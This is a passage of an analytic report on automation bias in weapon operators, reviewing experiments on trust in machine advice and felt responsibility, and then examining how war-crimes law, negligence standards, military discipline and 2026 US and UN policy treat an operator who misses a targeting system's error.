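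With the second version, the combined d′ was only 1.0 out of a possible 1.4, so the students did no better than they could have done alone. Their main mistake was to keep rejecting items after a green light, even though this system's green lights were right 99% of the time. The many false red lights seem to have made them distrust the green ones too. Similarly, a weapon that raises too many alarms could lead its operator to doubt it when it correctly identifies a friendly aircraft.

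The experiment changed the machine's criterion but not the students' points, so it is only indirect evidence about what happens when a law changes the consequences the operator faces.

### Feeling responsible for a small share

Students also rated their own contribution out of 7. Those with poor information gave themselves 2.5 with the good system and 4.3 with the poor one. Those with good information gave themselves 3.9 with the good system and 4.9 with the poor one. Across both experiments, average ratings closely followed the share of responsibility students had actually taken.

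These ratings depended more on how capable the students thought the system was than on how much they had actually contributed. An operator who thinks a weapon is excellent may therefore feel that the decision isn't really theirs, and a law that holds them responsible for it would have to overcome that impression.

However, the ratings don't quite measure felt responsibility. The students answered questions about how much they had used the system and whether they could have managed without it, not about whether they were accountable for the result.

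### What an observer sees

The people who judge an operator usually weren't at the console. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2022) ran the rectangle task with 30 pairs of engineering students. One student in each pair made the decisions while the other sat behind and watched. Every decision-maker had a d′ of 1 and again used both a poor system and a good one.

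The decision-makers interfered with the good system about as much as before, taking 49% of the responsibility when 12% was best. Both members of each pair noticed that the good system was better and that it left the person with less to do. But the observers saw less difference between the two systems. They rated the person's responsibility at 3.1 out of 7 with the good system and 4.2 with the poor one, while the decision-makers rated it at 2.5 and 4.5.

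When asked at the end to compare the systems, the decision-makers said they had relied much more on the good one. The observers thought the decision-makers had relied on it only slightly more. Douer and Meyer conclude that observers give too little weight to the system's abilities when they judge the user's part, and that managers may therefore blame users who were right to trust the system.

The higher rating for the good system doesn't prove that the observers were wrong. The decision-makers had interfered a good deal, so they may have underrated their own part. Ratings on a seven-point scale also can't be converted exactly into the model's percentages. The experiment shows more firmly that people sitting a metre apart and watching the same screen can disagree about how much the decision-maker contributed. An investigator who arrives weeks later, knowing that the target was a school bus,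 has less evidence of the operator's contribution than those observers had.

The two sides also explained failures differently. With the poor system, the person and the system were equally inaccurate, but the decision-makers rated themselves as better than the system. Observers who saw the poor system first tended to rate it slightly above the person. This difference alone may disappoint an operator who expects a fair hearing, even if nobody acts in bad faith.

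### Cadets and civilians

The students in these experiments had no military training. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave a targeting task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age who had attended university.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. For the main comparison, they used the easier trials with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer for themselves.

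| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice, adjusted for other differences | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians did, and rejected correct advice about as often. They seem to have been better at telling wrong advice from correct advice (higher sensitivity, in signal detection theory), rather than simply more suspicious of the machine (a different criterion).

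But the last row of the table may overstate how often people wrongly rejected advice. Kahn and colleagues counted someone as rejecting correct advice if they received it and didn't change their answer, though they acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI. The totals, 516 trials for cadets and 1,592 for civilians, are also about what one would expect if the researchers included trials in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, many of these "rejections" were people who already had the right answer and kept it. The 44% figure would then greatly exaggerate over-rejection, and we could learn little from the similarity between the two groups.

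The cadets' advantage on wrong advice is better established, but its cause is unclear. The study didn't vary how responsible participants were, so it can't show that responsibility helped. Cadets knew more about AI, had military training and expected to use such systems in their careers. They were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52% for civilians, which is barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to the machine's. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice aircraft are a rough measure of skill.

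The two groups also took part three years apart, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the civilians came from nine countries. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

Another result supports the idea that the cadets judged the advice more carefully. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. The civilians changed theirs about equally often in both cases. An army could apply this by telling operators how thoroughly it has tested each weapon and under what conditions.

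The civilians came from an earlier experiment with 9,000 adults on how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*). People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had about a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. This rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. A short introduction to AI meant to make operators more critical might therefore make some of them rely on it more.

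These percentages include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so a lower figure isn't necessarily better. People who had done well in practice also changed their answers less often, and people changed them more often when the aircraft were harder to identify. Both patterns are sensible, since people have less reason to change an answer when they can identify the aircraft themselves.

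## Do people who supervise machines feel responsible for the outcome?

A law that punishes operators for missing a machine's errors can change how they work only if they believe they are responsible for the outcome. There is some reason to doubt they will, because students who worked with an accurate computer rated their own contribution as small even though they had often interfered with its decisions.

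Felt responsibility differs from the *sense of agency*, which is the feeling of having caused something through one's own action. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* found that people who gave orders and people who only passed them on differed in how responsible they felt, but not measurably in their sense of agency. Most research on automation has measured the sense of agency, so it is only indirect evidence of whether operators feel responsible.

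### The moral buffer

Cummings thought that an interface could create a "moral buffer" between people and the harm they do, by hiding the victims and by giving people a machine to blame for the decision.

Cummings's evidence about distance comes partly from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s. An experimenter ordered participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. The victim was an actor and the shocks were fake. By her account, 70% of participants refused when they could see the victim, compared with 35% when the victim was somewhere else and out of contact. Milgram thought people at a distance know someone may be suffering but don't feel it, and he made the same point about bomber crews.

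Cummings also drew on the military historian and psychologist Dave Grossman, who argues that soldiers' resistance to killing weakens as their distance from the enemy grows. He reports that soldiers have often refused to kill in hand-to-hand combat but almost never from far away. In his view, video screens and thermal sights add a "mechanical" distance by making the target seem less human.

As evidence that people blame machines, Cummings cited interviews with 29 male computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. She also gave the example of APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment would be futile. A doctor who follows it could say that the computer had decided to turn off life support.

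Only part of this is evidence about operators. Milgram's experiments show that distance from a victim makes people more willing to obey an order to hurt someone, but no computer advised his participants. Grossman compares soldiers whose situations differ in many ways besides distance. A bomber crew, for example, works as a team and never has to fight anyone face to face. The students in the interviews judged computers rather than their own actions, and the hospital example is hypothetical. Cummings was therefore drawing an analogy, and said only that an interface might weaken its user's sense of responsibility.

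A moral buffer would also affect an operator's willingness to do harm more directly than it would affect how carefully they check a target. Someone who feels nothing for the people in a vehicle might still look closely at whether it is a military one. And a Patriot operator who believes the object on the screen is an unmanned missile will not think there is anyone aboard to feel for, however vivid the display.

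*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* provides some evidence involving a real machine. People who involved an AI in dividing money gave significantly less to the other person, and those who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. But these people chose whether to use the AI and could profit from being selfish, and neither is normally true of a weapon operator.

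### One option or several

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested whether a machine's help makes its supervisor feel less responsible. In their online experiment, 274 people watched ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone that flew itself. Ten seconds before the end of each video, an alarm warned of a problem such as strong wind, a low battery or an obstacle. When the video stopped, participants had up to seven seconds to choose what the drone should do.

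The screen always showed six actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately. For some participants, a simulated AI greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe. Each person could select from six, four, two or just one action, or reject them all.

In each of the first nine situations, one action saved the drone, and the AI never greyed out that action. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

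People with one option felt significantly less responsible than people with two, four or six. They also saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash, and felt they understood the crash less. Over the first nine situations, they had decided faster and more accurately than everyone else, unsurprisingly, since the only action they could select was the right one. Felt responsibility and accuracy did not differ significantly among people with two, four and six options.

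Faas and colleagues see a dilemma in this. Leaving the supervisor only the safe action prevents the most crashes, but it weakens the responsibility the supervisor was there to provide. Removing some of the bad options while leaving a choice did not weaken responsibility, but it did not significantly improve accuracy either.

Low felt responsibility matters mainly when the AI makes a mistake, because the supervisor then has to reject the only action offered. People given one option rejected it in only 22 of about 700 decisions, although doing nothing could not save the drone in this task. A weapon operator who can approve or reject a single target is in a better position, since rejecting it is often safe. In that respect, the operator may be more like the people given two options.

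All participants rated their responsibility for a crash that none of them could have prevented. Those with several options felt more responsible than those with only one. They had little reason to suspect that no option would work, because the nine earlier situations had each had a right answer. This result suggests that a choice only has to seem meaningful for people to feel responsible, although Faas and colleagues conclude that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice.

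*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that supervisors are morally responsible only if they can change the outcome, know enough about the situation and control their own actions. It doesn't count "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work, as ways to change the outcome. An army that gave its operators such buttons might make them feel more responsible for an accident without helping them prevent it.

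The number of options may not explain the whole difference. People with one option had seen the AI's choice save the drone in nearly every earlier situation, so they had good reason to blame the AI when it failed. The others had made mistakes of their own, and may have assumed that they had also caused the last crash. It is unclear whether blame moved to the machine. Faas and colleagues conclude that ratings of the AI's and the developer's responsibility stayed the same, but their detailed results show a significant difference in how responsible people with one option and people with six rated the AI.

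The participants were also inexperienced, and no real drone or person was at risk. They rated their responsibility only once, after making all their decisions, so the experiment can't show whether feeling responsible made anyone more careful.

*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, suggests that a longer experiment might have found a larger effect. Participants repeatedly rated how meaningful their work felt. After the first situation, people with one option rated it about 0.3 points lower than people with six did. By the ninth, the gap had grown to about 0.7 points. Among people who had a choice, those who felt freer to make their own decisions also decided more accurately. But as with the pilots who said they felt accountable, this is only a correlation. People may feel freer because they know what to do.

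### Pressing the button without feeling in control

People tend to underestimate the time between their own deliberate actions and the effects. Psychologists call this *intentional binding*. They use it to measure the sense of agency indirectly, because people can easily overstate how much control they had when asked.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, combined this measure with direct questions. Thirteen volunteers at ONERA supervised a simulated aircraft and had to avoid other traffic. The computer always detected the conflict, but the volunteers' part in resolving it varied:

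- They chose a new heading, set it and pressed a button to carry it out.
- The computer chose the heading, and they set it and pressed the button.
- The computer chose and set the heading, and they only pressed the button.
- The computer did everything, and they watched.

At each step down this list, volunteers rated their role in causing the manoeuvre lower. They also perceived a longer delay before its result, which suggests a weaker sense of agency. Approving a target that a machine has selected is most like the third arrangement, in which the manoeuvre depended on the volunteers' button press, but they felt less like its cause than when they had also set the heading.

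These volunteers did less at each step, so their lower ratings may have accurately described their share of the work. Berberian and colleagues had not yet tested whether people with a stronger sense of agency also perform better, and without that link the experiment can't show that a weaker sense of agency does any harm.

Automation doesn't always reduce the feeling of control. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) had 60 people use a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target while a computer secretly corrected part of their error. People felt more in control when the computer removed a third of the error than when it removed none. When it removed 80% to 90%, they felt about as much in control as they did without help. Their ratings fell significantly below that level only at 95% and under full automation.

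The difference probably comes from the task. Ueda's participants moved the joystick throughout, and the cursor mostly went where they wanted, so they could take credit for the computer's corrections. A weapon supervisor who waits for a request and presses a button is more like Berberian's volunteers. Ueda's results suggest that if an army gave operators more to do by hand, they might feel in control of something the machine was mostly doing.

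### Soldiers who follow orders

Military operators also work under orders, which can weaken the sense of agency even without a machine. According to *Only giving orders?*, this happens whatever the social status of the person who gives the order. The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people also had a weaker sense of agency when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted themselves. A commander and an operator could therefore both feel that a strike was not quite their own doing.

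In a Belgian study, *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020), participants could give another person a real, painful shock for money. Sometimes they chose freely, and sometimes an experimenter told them what to do. After each key press, they estimated the delay before a tone.

Civilian students showed a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely than when they obeyed. First-year officer cadets showed no such difference, because their sense of agency was weak even when they chose freely. In a second experiment, the same was true of new cadets and privates, but not of 30 senior cadets with about five years of officer training. When the senior cadets chose freely, their sense of agency was significantly stronger than the privates' and similar to the civilians'.

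Caspar and colleagues suggest that officer training restores the sense of agency by emphasising accountability, but the evidence is tentative. The researchers compared different people rather than following the same cadets for five years. Senior cadets also had far more education than privates, and commanded others. They had an advantage over the other groups on the measure of agency only when they chose freely, not when they followed orders. An operator who treats the machine's recommendation as an order might therefore benefit little from such training, though the experiment didn't test this because it involved no automation.

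### Handing responsibility to the aid

None of these experiments connects a weak sense of agency or responsibility to missed machine errors. The closest evidence comes from Skitka's flight-simulator questionnaire, where students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" had made more errors. Differences in their answers could account statistically for about 19% of the variation in omission errors and 44% in commission errors.

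These correlations are strong for a questionnaire, but they don't show causation. The question was also about what the aid had allowed, so a student could agree and still feel fully responsible for the flight.

### Does it help to say "you are responsible"?

Telling people they are responsible can change what they say. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) describes an experiment by Obhi and Hall in which people shared a task with a computer. When the researchers told participants they had caused the outcome, the participants agreed. But their time estimates did not show the sense of agency that people had when working with another person.

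Didion and colleagues found a similar split. In their second experiment, they analysed the results of 47 people who pressed a key to instruct a computer, which then spoke a direction and moved a game character to win or lose points. Participants' time estimates showed no sign that they felt they had caused the movement. However, they mostly judged afterwards that they had caused it if they had chosen the direction themselves, and that they had not if they had only pressed the space bar and the computer had picked a direction at random.

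A legal duty could work through this kind of considered judgement, because an operator can conclude that a decision is theirs without an immediate feeling of control. Didion and colleagues recommend designing systems that make people stop and think about their responsibility, but that takes time. Their participants made the judgement after the event, whereas an operator has to make it before firing. A Maven reviewer may have a few minutes to do so, but ten seconds is probably too short for a Patriot operator.

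Telling operators that they are responsible is therefore unlikely to restore the immediate feeling of control that a design has removed. It may persuade them that the decision is theirs if they also make a specific choice that affects the outcome, but even then they may not check more carefully. The recruiters who read about their legal duty reported feeling more responsible but did not open significantly more pages. If operators have only one option and no other information, they are largely right to believe that the machine decided, and telling them otherwise prepares them to take the blame without helping them prevent the error.

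Changing the task might do more. Faas and colleagues mention systems that show the AI's answer only after users have made an initial decision. A targeting officer could likewise record what they think a building is before seeing the machine's label. The officer would then have made their own specific judgement, and would have a reason to look again if the label differed.

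## Does the law hold an operator responsible for missing a machine's error?

An officer who writes down what they think a building is before seeing the machine's label also leaves a record of what they believed. That belief could decide a war-crimes trial, because under the rules of the International Criminal Court (ICC), an operator who honestly believed a wrong label is not guilty of attacking civilians, however careless the belief was. Military discipline can punish carelessness, but usually with lighter penalties.

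### Three operators and one civilian car

In Coco's example, an armed drone mistakes a civilian car for a military vehicle and the operator approves the strike. In a second version, the drone begins the attack by itself and the operator lets it continue. Criminal guilt depends heavily on what the operator knew, and operators who make this mistake can know very different things:

- An *uninformed* operator sees only a blurred shape and the drone's label.
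- An *inattentive* operator could open a second camera feed that shows a family in the car, but trusts the label and never does.
- A *doubtful* operator suspects that the label is wrong and lets the strike go ahead anyway.

People who want liability to improve supervision mainly hope to change the inattentive operator, who shows automation bias, because the uninformed operator has nothing to check and the doubtful operator has already noticed the problem.

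### Intent and knowledge

A crime normally consists of a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*). Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC, requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. People intend an act if they mean to do it. They intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". They know a circumstance, such as that a car is civilian, if they are aware of it.

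In 2009, ICC judges in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba held that a person's awareness that a result will happen counts as intent only if it is close to certainty. Someone who foresees that the result may happen, and accepts the risk, does not intend it.

To convict the drone's operator of intentionally attacking civilians, a prosecutor would have to prove three things:

1. The operator directed an attack.
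2. Its object was civilians who were taking no direct part in the fighting.
3. The operator intended those civilians to be its object.

Approving the strike probably satisfies the first requirement, and the family's presence in the car satisfies the second. The uninformed and inattentive operators do not meet the third because both thought they were attacking a military vehicle. The doubtful operator probably does not meet it either, unless the doubt came close to certainty. In the *Katanga* and *Ntaganda* cases, ICC judges accepted the indiscriminate nature of an attack as evidence of intent. But Coco writes that even on that approach, the accused must at least have known that civilians were there.

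Knowing the weapon's error rate doesn't change this. Suppose 20 of its 1,000 recommendations are wrong. An operator who approves all of them can be nearly certain that some strikes will hit the wrong target. But the charge concerns the strike on one car, and as far as the operator could tell, that strike had a 2% chance of being wrong.

### Honest but unreasonable mistakes

Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it means the accused lacked the required state of mind. The mistake has to be honest but not necessarily reasonable. An inattentive operator can therefore rely on their own failure to check, because that failure is why they didn't know about the family.

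Judges can still treat an unreasonable belief as a sign that the operator is lying. If the family was plainly visible on the main screen, they may not believe an operator who claims to have seen a military vehicle. They have less reason to disbelieve one who never opened the second feed. A defence lawyer could also cite the flight-simulator experiments to show how common such mistakes are.

Some mistakes make no legal difference. If an operator thinks the drone is attacking one civilian when it is attacking another, the operator still intended to attack a civilian.

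The legal scholar McFarland has proposed that judges treat *wilful blindness* as knowledge, which would let them convict some operators who avoid the truth. A wilfully blind person realises that something is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it so that they can later deny knowing it. An operator who kept the second feed closed for fear of what it would show might meet this test, but one who simply trusted the drone would not. Coco notes that no ICC case has adopted the proposal, and that even a wilfully blind operator might lack the intent to attack civilians.

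### Civilians the machine did not detect

Suppose instead the vehicle really is military, but the drone fails to detect a crowd of civilians beside it. The relevant crime is then launching an attack that will cause *clearly excessive* incidental harm compared with the expected military advantage. To be guilty, the operator must know that the attack will cause such harm.

For most crimes that involve a value judgement, the ICC's official explanation of its crimes doesn't require a prosecutor to prove that the accused made the judgement personally. This crime is an exception, because the accused must have weighed the harm against the advantage. An operator who missed the crowd because of automation bias never weighed the harm to it, so again isn't guilty of the crime. Someone who noticed the crowd and considered the harm is more exposed to prosecution than someone who didn't look.

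### Letting the machine fire

If an operator on the loop does nothing before the drone kills the family, it is unclear whether the operator "directed" an attack. Coco assumes for the sake of argument that a supervisor can direct an attack by doing nothing, and refers readers to Marta Bo's 2023 article, *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

Criminal law generally punishes a failure to act only if the person had a legal duty to act and was able to. An order to supervise the drone might create the duty. The operator's ability to act would depend on the time available, and ten seconds may not be enough. The Rome Statute has no general rule on omissions, so a prosecutor would also have to persuade the judges that letting the attack continue counts as directing it.

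Even then, the operator must have had the same intent and knowledge as someone who approved the strike, so the inattentive operator would still be innocent. The uncertainty matters more for an operator who recognises the car as civilian and deliberately lets the drone fire. If the same operator had been in the loop and pressed an approval button, the prosecutor could have pointed to a clear act. An army that switches a weapon between the two modes may therefore unintentionally change its operators' legal exposure.

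### Recklessness may discourage checking

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which the UN created to try crimes from the wars of the 1990s, used a broader standard. In the *Galić* and *Strugar* cases, its judges accepted recklessness, but not ordinary negligence, as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. A person is reckless under this standard if they are not certain of a result but accept that it may happen.

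Under this standard, the operator who had doubts could be guilty, but the inattentive operator could not, because they never thought about the risk. It is also not settled whether recklessness is enough for war crimes in general. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, report that the unpredictability of these weapons has revived an old dispute over this question.

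It is also hard to say how much awareness makes someone reckless. An operator who learned in training that the weapon is wrong 2% of the time knows that any strike may hit the wrong target. If that knowledge were enough, every approval would be reckless. Coco reads recklessness more narrowly, as covering operators who foresaw a possible error and had reasons to be more cautious. A strange shape on the screen might be such a reason, but a general error rate probably would not.

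A recklessness rule could give operators a reason not to check. An operator who opens the second feed and sees an ambiguous shape knows about a specific risk, and could face prosecution for approving the strike. An operator who leaves the feed closed can truthfully claim to have suspected nothing. Operators who check can protect themselves by rejecting every target that raises the slightest doubt, but they would then reject some valid targets. No experiment has tested whether operators reason this way, and many would want to avoid killing a family whatever the law was.

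### Negligence and strict liability

A negligence standard would cover an inattentive operator because it applies to people who fail to notice a risk they should have noticed. The US Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute drafted as a guide for lawmakers, requires the risk to be substantial and unjustifiable, and the failure to notice it to be a "gross deviation" from the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. English law defines negligence similarly, but its general definition doesn't include the word "gross". Neither definition is a rule about war crimes, but a legislature could base one on either.

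A court would then have to decide what a reasonable operator would have done. Almost everyone sometimes follows a machine's wrong advice, which makes it harder to call such a mistake a gross deviation. But a reasonable person is not simply an average one, and a court could expect trained operators to open a camera feed that takes two seconds to read.

Very reliable weapons create a harder problem, because an operator with poor information may do best by accepting almost every recommendation. An operator who does this will occasionally kill someone whom a more suspicious operator would have spared. To judge the operator fairly, a court would have to ask whether this policy was reasonable across all the targets, while looking at evidence about the one chosen in error.

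Under *strict liability*, the prosecutor doesn't have to prove a guilty state of mind. All three operators would be guilty, including the one who had nothing to check. If a weapon is wrong 2% of the time, its errors are independent, and the operator can't spot them, an operator who approved 50 strikes would have a 64% chance of committing at least one crime, however careful they were.

The two standards also give operators different incentives. Under a negligence rule, an operator who checks properly avoids punishment even if the strike turns out to be wrong. Under strict liability, checking protects the operator only if it reveals the error, and only rejecting the target is sure to avoid punishment. Strict liability is therefore more likely to make operators reject too many targets, especially when they have poor information.

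### Commanders

Article 28 of the Rome Statute has a stricter rule for military commanders, who can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew *or should have known* about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is close to negligence, so the rule seems to fit a commander who ignores signs that a crew approves everything the machine suggests.

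However, the rule applies only if subordinates have committed crimes. If the crew members are innocent because they honestly believed the machine, their commander has no crime to answer for. Coco considers this the more promising use of command responsibility, but for this reason doubts that it would work.

The legal scholars Buchan and Tsagourias have suggested that a commander could instead answer for the weapon's own actions. They argue that "crime" in this rule can mean a prohibited act, even if no one is morally to blame for it. On the usual view, subordinates must be human, and Coco finds no support for the alternative in case law or state practice. Exposing the commander to punishment might also improve training and staffing, but it would not make the operator directly answerable.

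### States

A state is responsible for breaches of the laws of war by its soldiers and other agents, even if nobody has committed a crime. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which most states have joined, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. An inattentive operator may break that rule, and the state may then owe compensation.

Bo and colleagues point out that international law has not made failing to take precautions a crime in itself, and that lawyers disagree about when an unintended incident counts as a breach. If a programmer, an intelligence officer and an operator each contributed to a strike, it may be hard to establish who broke which rule and when.

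The law can hold a state responsible for its operator's error, but then the state, not the operator, pays the compensation. The government might respond by improving its weapons, or it might treat the compensation as a cost of war and change nothing.

### Military discipline

States can punish operators for carelessness under their own military law without convicting them of a war crime. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code of the US armed forces, covers dereliction of duty, and neglect is enough for a conviction. Britain's Armed Forces Act 2006 has a similar offence of performing a duty negligently. National law is especially important for American operators because the United States has not joined the International Criminal Court.

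An operator is derelict under Article 92 only if they had a duty that they knew or should have known about. If the unit's rules say that operators must open the second feed before approving a strike, the inattentive operator has broken a clear duty. Without such a rule, a prosecutor would have to rely on a vaguer duty, such as the general requirement to operate weapons with appropriate care. A service member who did their best but lacked the ability to do the job is not derelict, so a poorly trained operator may have a defence.

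Dereliction of duty can cover both wrongly accepting a machine's warning and wrongly rejecting it. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed a computer's warning of an American missile attack as a false alarm. If the missiles had been real, his superiors could have called the same decision neglect. A duty to check carefully before accepting or rejecting a warning would not favour either answer, unlike an offence that covers only wrongful attacks.

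The table shows which of the three operators could be guilty under each standard if they approved the strike on the car.

| Standard | Uninformed | Inattentive | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome Statute, attacking civilians | No | No | Probably not |
| Recklessness, Yugoslavia tribunal | No | No | Yes, with reasons for caution |
| Negligence, Model Penal Code | No | Yes, if the lapse was gross | Yes, if the risk was substantial and unjustifiable |
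| Strict liability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dereliction of duty, US military law | No | Yes, if they neglected a duty | Yes, if they neglected a duty |

### The error that war-crimes law excuses

Supporters of liability most want to influence inattentive operators, yet war-crimes law usually treats such an operator's mistake as a defence. An operator who learned exactly what the Rome Statute requires would find that honest inattention doesn't lead to conviction. Making the present law clearer could therefore reduce operators' fear of prosecution. But most operators probably don't know the law in that much detail and may fear prosecution anyway.

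The first step of the chain, that the law covers the operator's error, therefore fails for the main war crimes but can hold for military discipline. This weakens the case for a new offence. If a careless US operator already risks a conviction for dereliction, supporters have to show that a heavier penalty or a more explicit rule would add something. The less armies enforce discipline now, the more either change might add.

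### Proposals to close the gap

Ohlin, another legal scholar, has proposed a new offence of "recklessly perpetrating an international crime", which would make it easier to convict operators who had doubts. But Coco points out that a mistake caused by automation bias can also keep an operator from being aware of the risk. Ohlin's offence would therefore not cover inattentive operators unless courts extended recklessness to people who never noticed the danger.

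Coco proposes an offence based on negligence or strict liability, which could cover that operator. Sentences could be lower than for intentional war crimes, because the operator is less to blame. He argues that people try less hard when they feel a choice belongs to someone else, including a machine, but concedes that the evidence that accountability helps is disputed. He also puts training before any new crime, saying that operators first need to know how the machine can fail and have the means to recognise its errors. He thinks designers should make those errors easier to see.

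Another of his ideas is to make operators explain fully why they approved a target or chose not to veto it. The idea comes from a report on automated decisions in criminal justice, where officials may have hours to write an explanation. At the Iran campaign's rate of about 340 targets a day, five-minute explanations would take about 28 hours of staff time daily, which a large headquarters could manage. A Patriot operator with ten seconds to act could write the explanation only afterwards, when they would already have a decision to defend.

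Requiring a written explanation could also make it harder for operators to benefit from not looking. If the form asked which sources they had checked, an inattentive operator would have to leave the answer blank, lie, or open the second feed. Investigators could compare the answer with the weapon's digital logs, which Bo and colleagues think may help trace decisions to particular people. A blank answer would not prove intent, but it could be strong evidence of negligence. The form would work less well for operators on the loop, who may never have made a conscious decision that they could explain.

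### Is it fair to punish inattention?

Many lawyers hold that the state should punish people only for what they are personally to blame for, a principle known as *individual culpability*. Coco acknowledges that his suggestion may conflict with this principle but does not address that debate.

Strict liability conflicts with it most clearly, because courts would convict the uninformed operator, who did nothing wrong. Lighter sentences would reduce the injustice without removing it. Soldiers often can't choose their posts or refuse a shift, which weakens the possible defense that operators accept the risk when they take the job.

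Negligence is harder to judge. Defenders of negligence liability say that a person can be to blame for failing to notice something, as a driver is when reading a text message at the wheel. Critics can reply that the driver chose to pick up the phone, whereas automation bias can be unconscious. The answer may depend on whether the operator skipped a step they could have chosen to take, such as opening a camera feed before each approval. It is much harder to choose to stay suspicious of a machine that hasn't failed for three months.

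Fairness and deterrence often support the same rule. An operator who had no means of catching an error is not to blame for missing it, and threatening them with punishment will not help them catch the next one. Holding operators responsible only for specific, feasible checks would be fairer than holding them responsible for every error, and they would know more clearly what to do.

Others question how much it should matter whether a human can be held responsible. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly, when biases and emotions distort real soldiers' decisions in combat. If he is right, a weapon that wrongly kills fewer people than soldiers do might be preferable even if nobody could be convicted for its errors, and a state could still owe the victims compensation. People who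 think a person should answer for the harm will be less willing to accept such a weapon.

### US rules in 2026

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It includes the principle that personnel should use appropriate judgement and care "while remaining responsible" for how they develop and use AI. It sets no penalty for operators who fail to do so, and it does not contain the term "automation bias".

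Its more specific requirements concern the people who design weapons and train crews. Displays must be easy for trained operators to understand and must give clear feedback on what the system is doing. The armed services must certify that operators have had suitable training. These rules address some causes of automation bias without mentioning it, and they don't depend on an operator's fear of punishment.

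New autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials, but the directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption makes military sense because such attacks leave little time to deliberate. But the lack of time also makes errors hardest for the operator to catch.

The Department of War may have changed these rules since mid-August 2026, when its *DoW Directives* list still showed the January 2023 version of the directive. President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that gave the department 90 days to update the directive, which put the deadline in early September.

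The accountability paragraph in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) makes commanders and agency heads responsible for ensuring that their organisations don't use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. It contains no rule about an operator who approves the wrong target. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum as placing accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

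Congress has considered putting some of these policies into law. A Senate committee approved a defence bill on 10 June. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the bill emphasises human judgement and ultimate human responsibility while urging the military to "maximize uses" of the technology. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill doesn't explain what human judgement would involve. The bill would, however, require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. These reports could show how often operators miss errors, which would help lawmakers decide whether to try a new penalty.

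### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A group of government experts agreed on guiding principles in 2019. One, which Bo and colleagues quote, is that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another is that there should be accountability under existing international law, including through "a responsible chain of human command and control".

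These principles rule out blaming the machine, but they don't settle who is to blame or how careless a person must have been to be held responsible. A government could accept both principles and still treat an inattentive operator as innocent. Bo and colleagues recommend that states spell out the intent, knowledge and care they expect from each person involved.

The experts have since drafted possible elements of an agreement. The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. A drone that always needs permission to fire might fall outside this description, even though the family in the car would be in the same danger if an operator approved every request without looking. The wording was provisional, since the experts had agreed that nothing was final until they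 reached consensus on everything.

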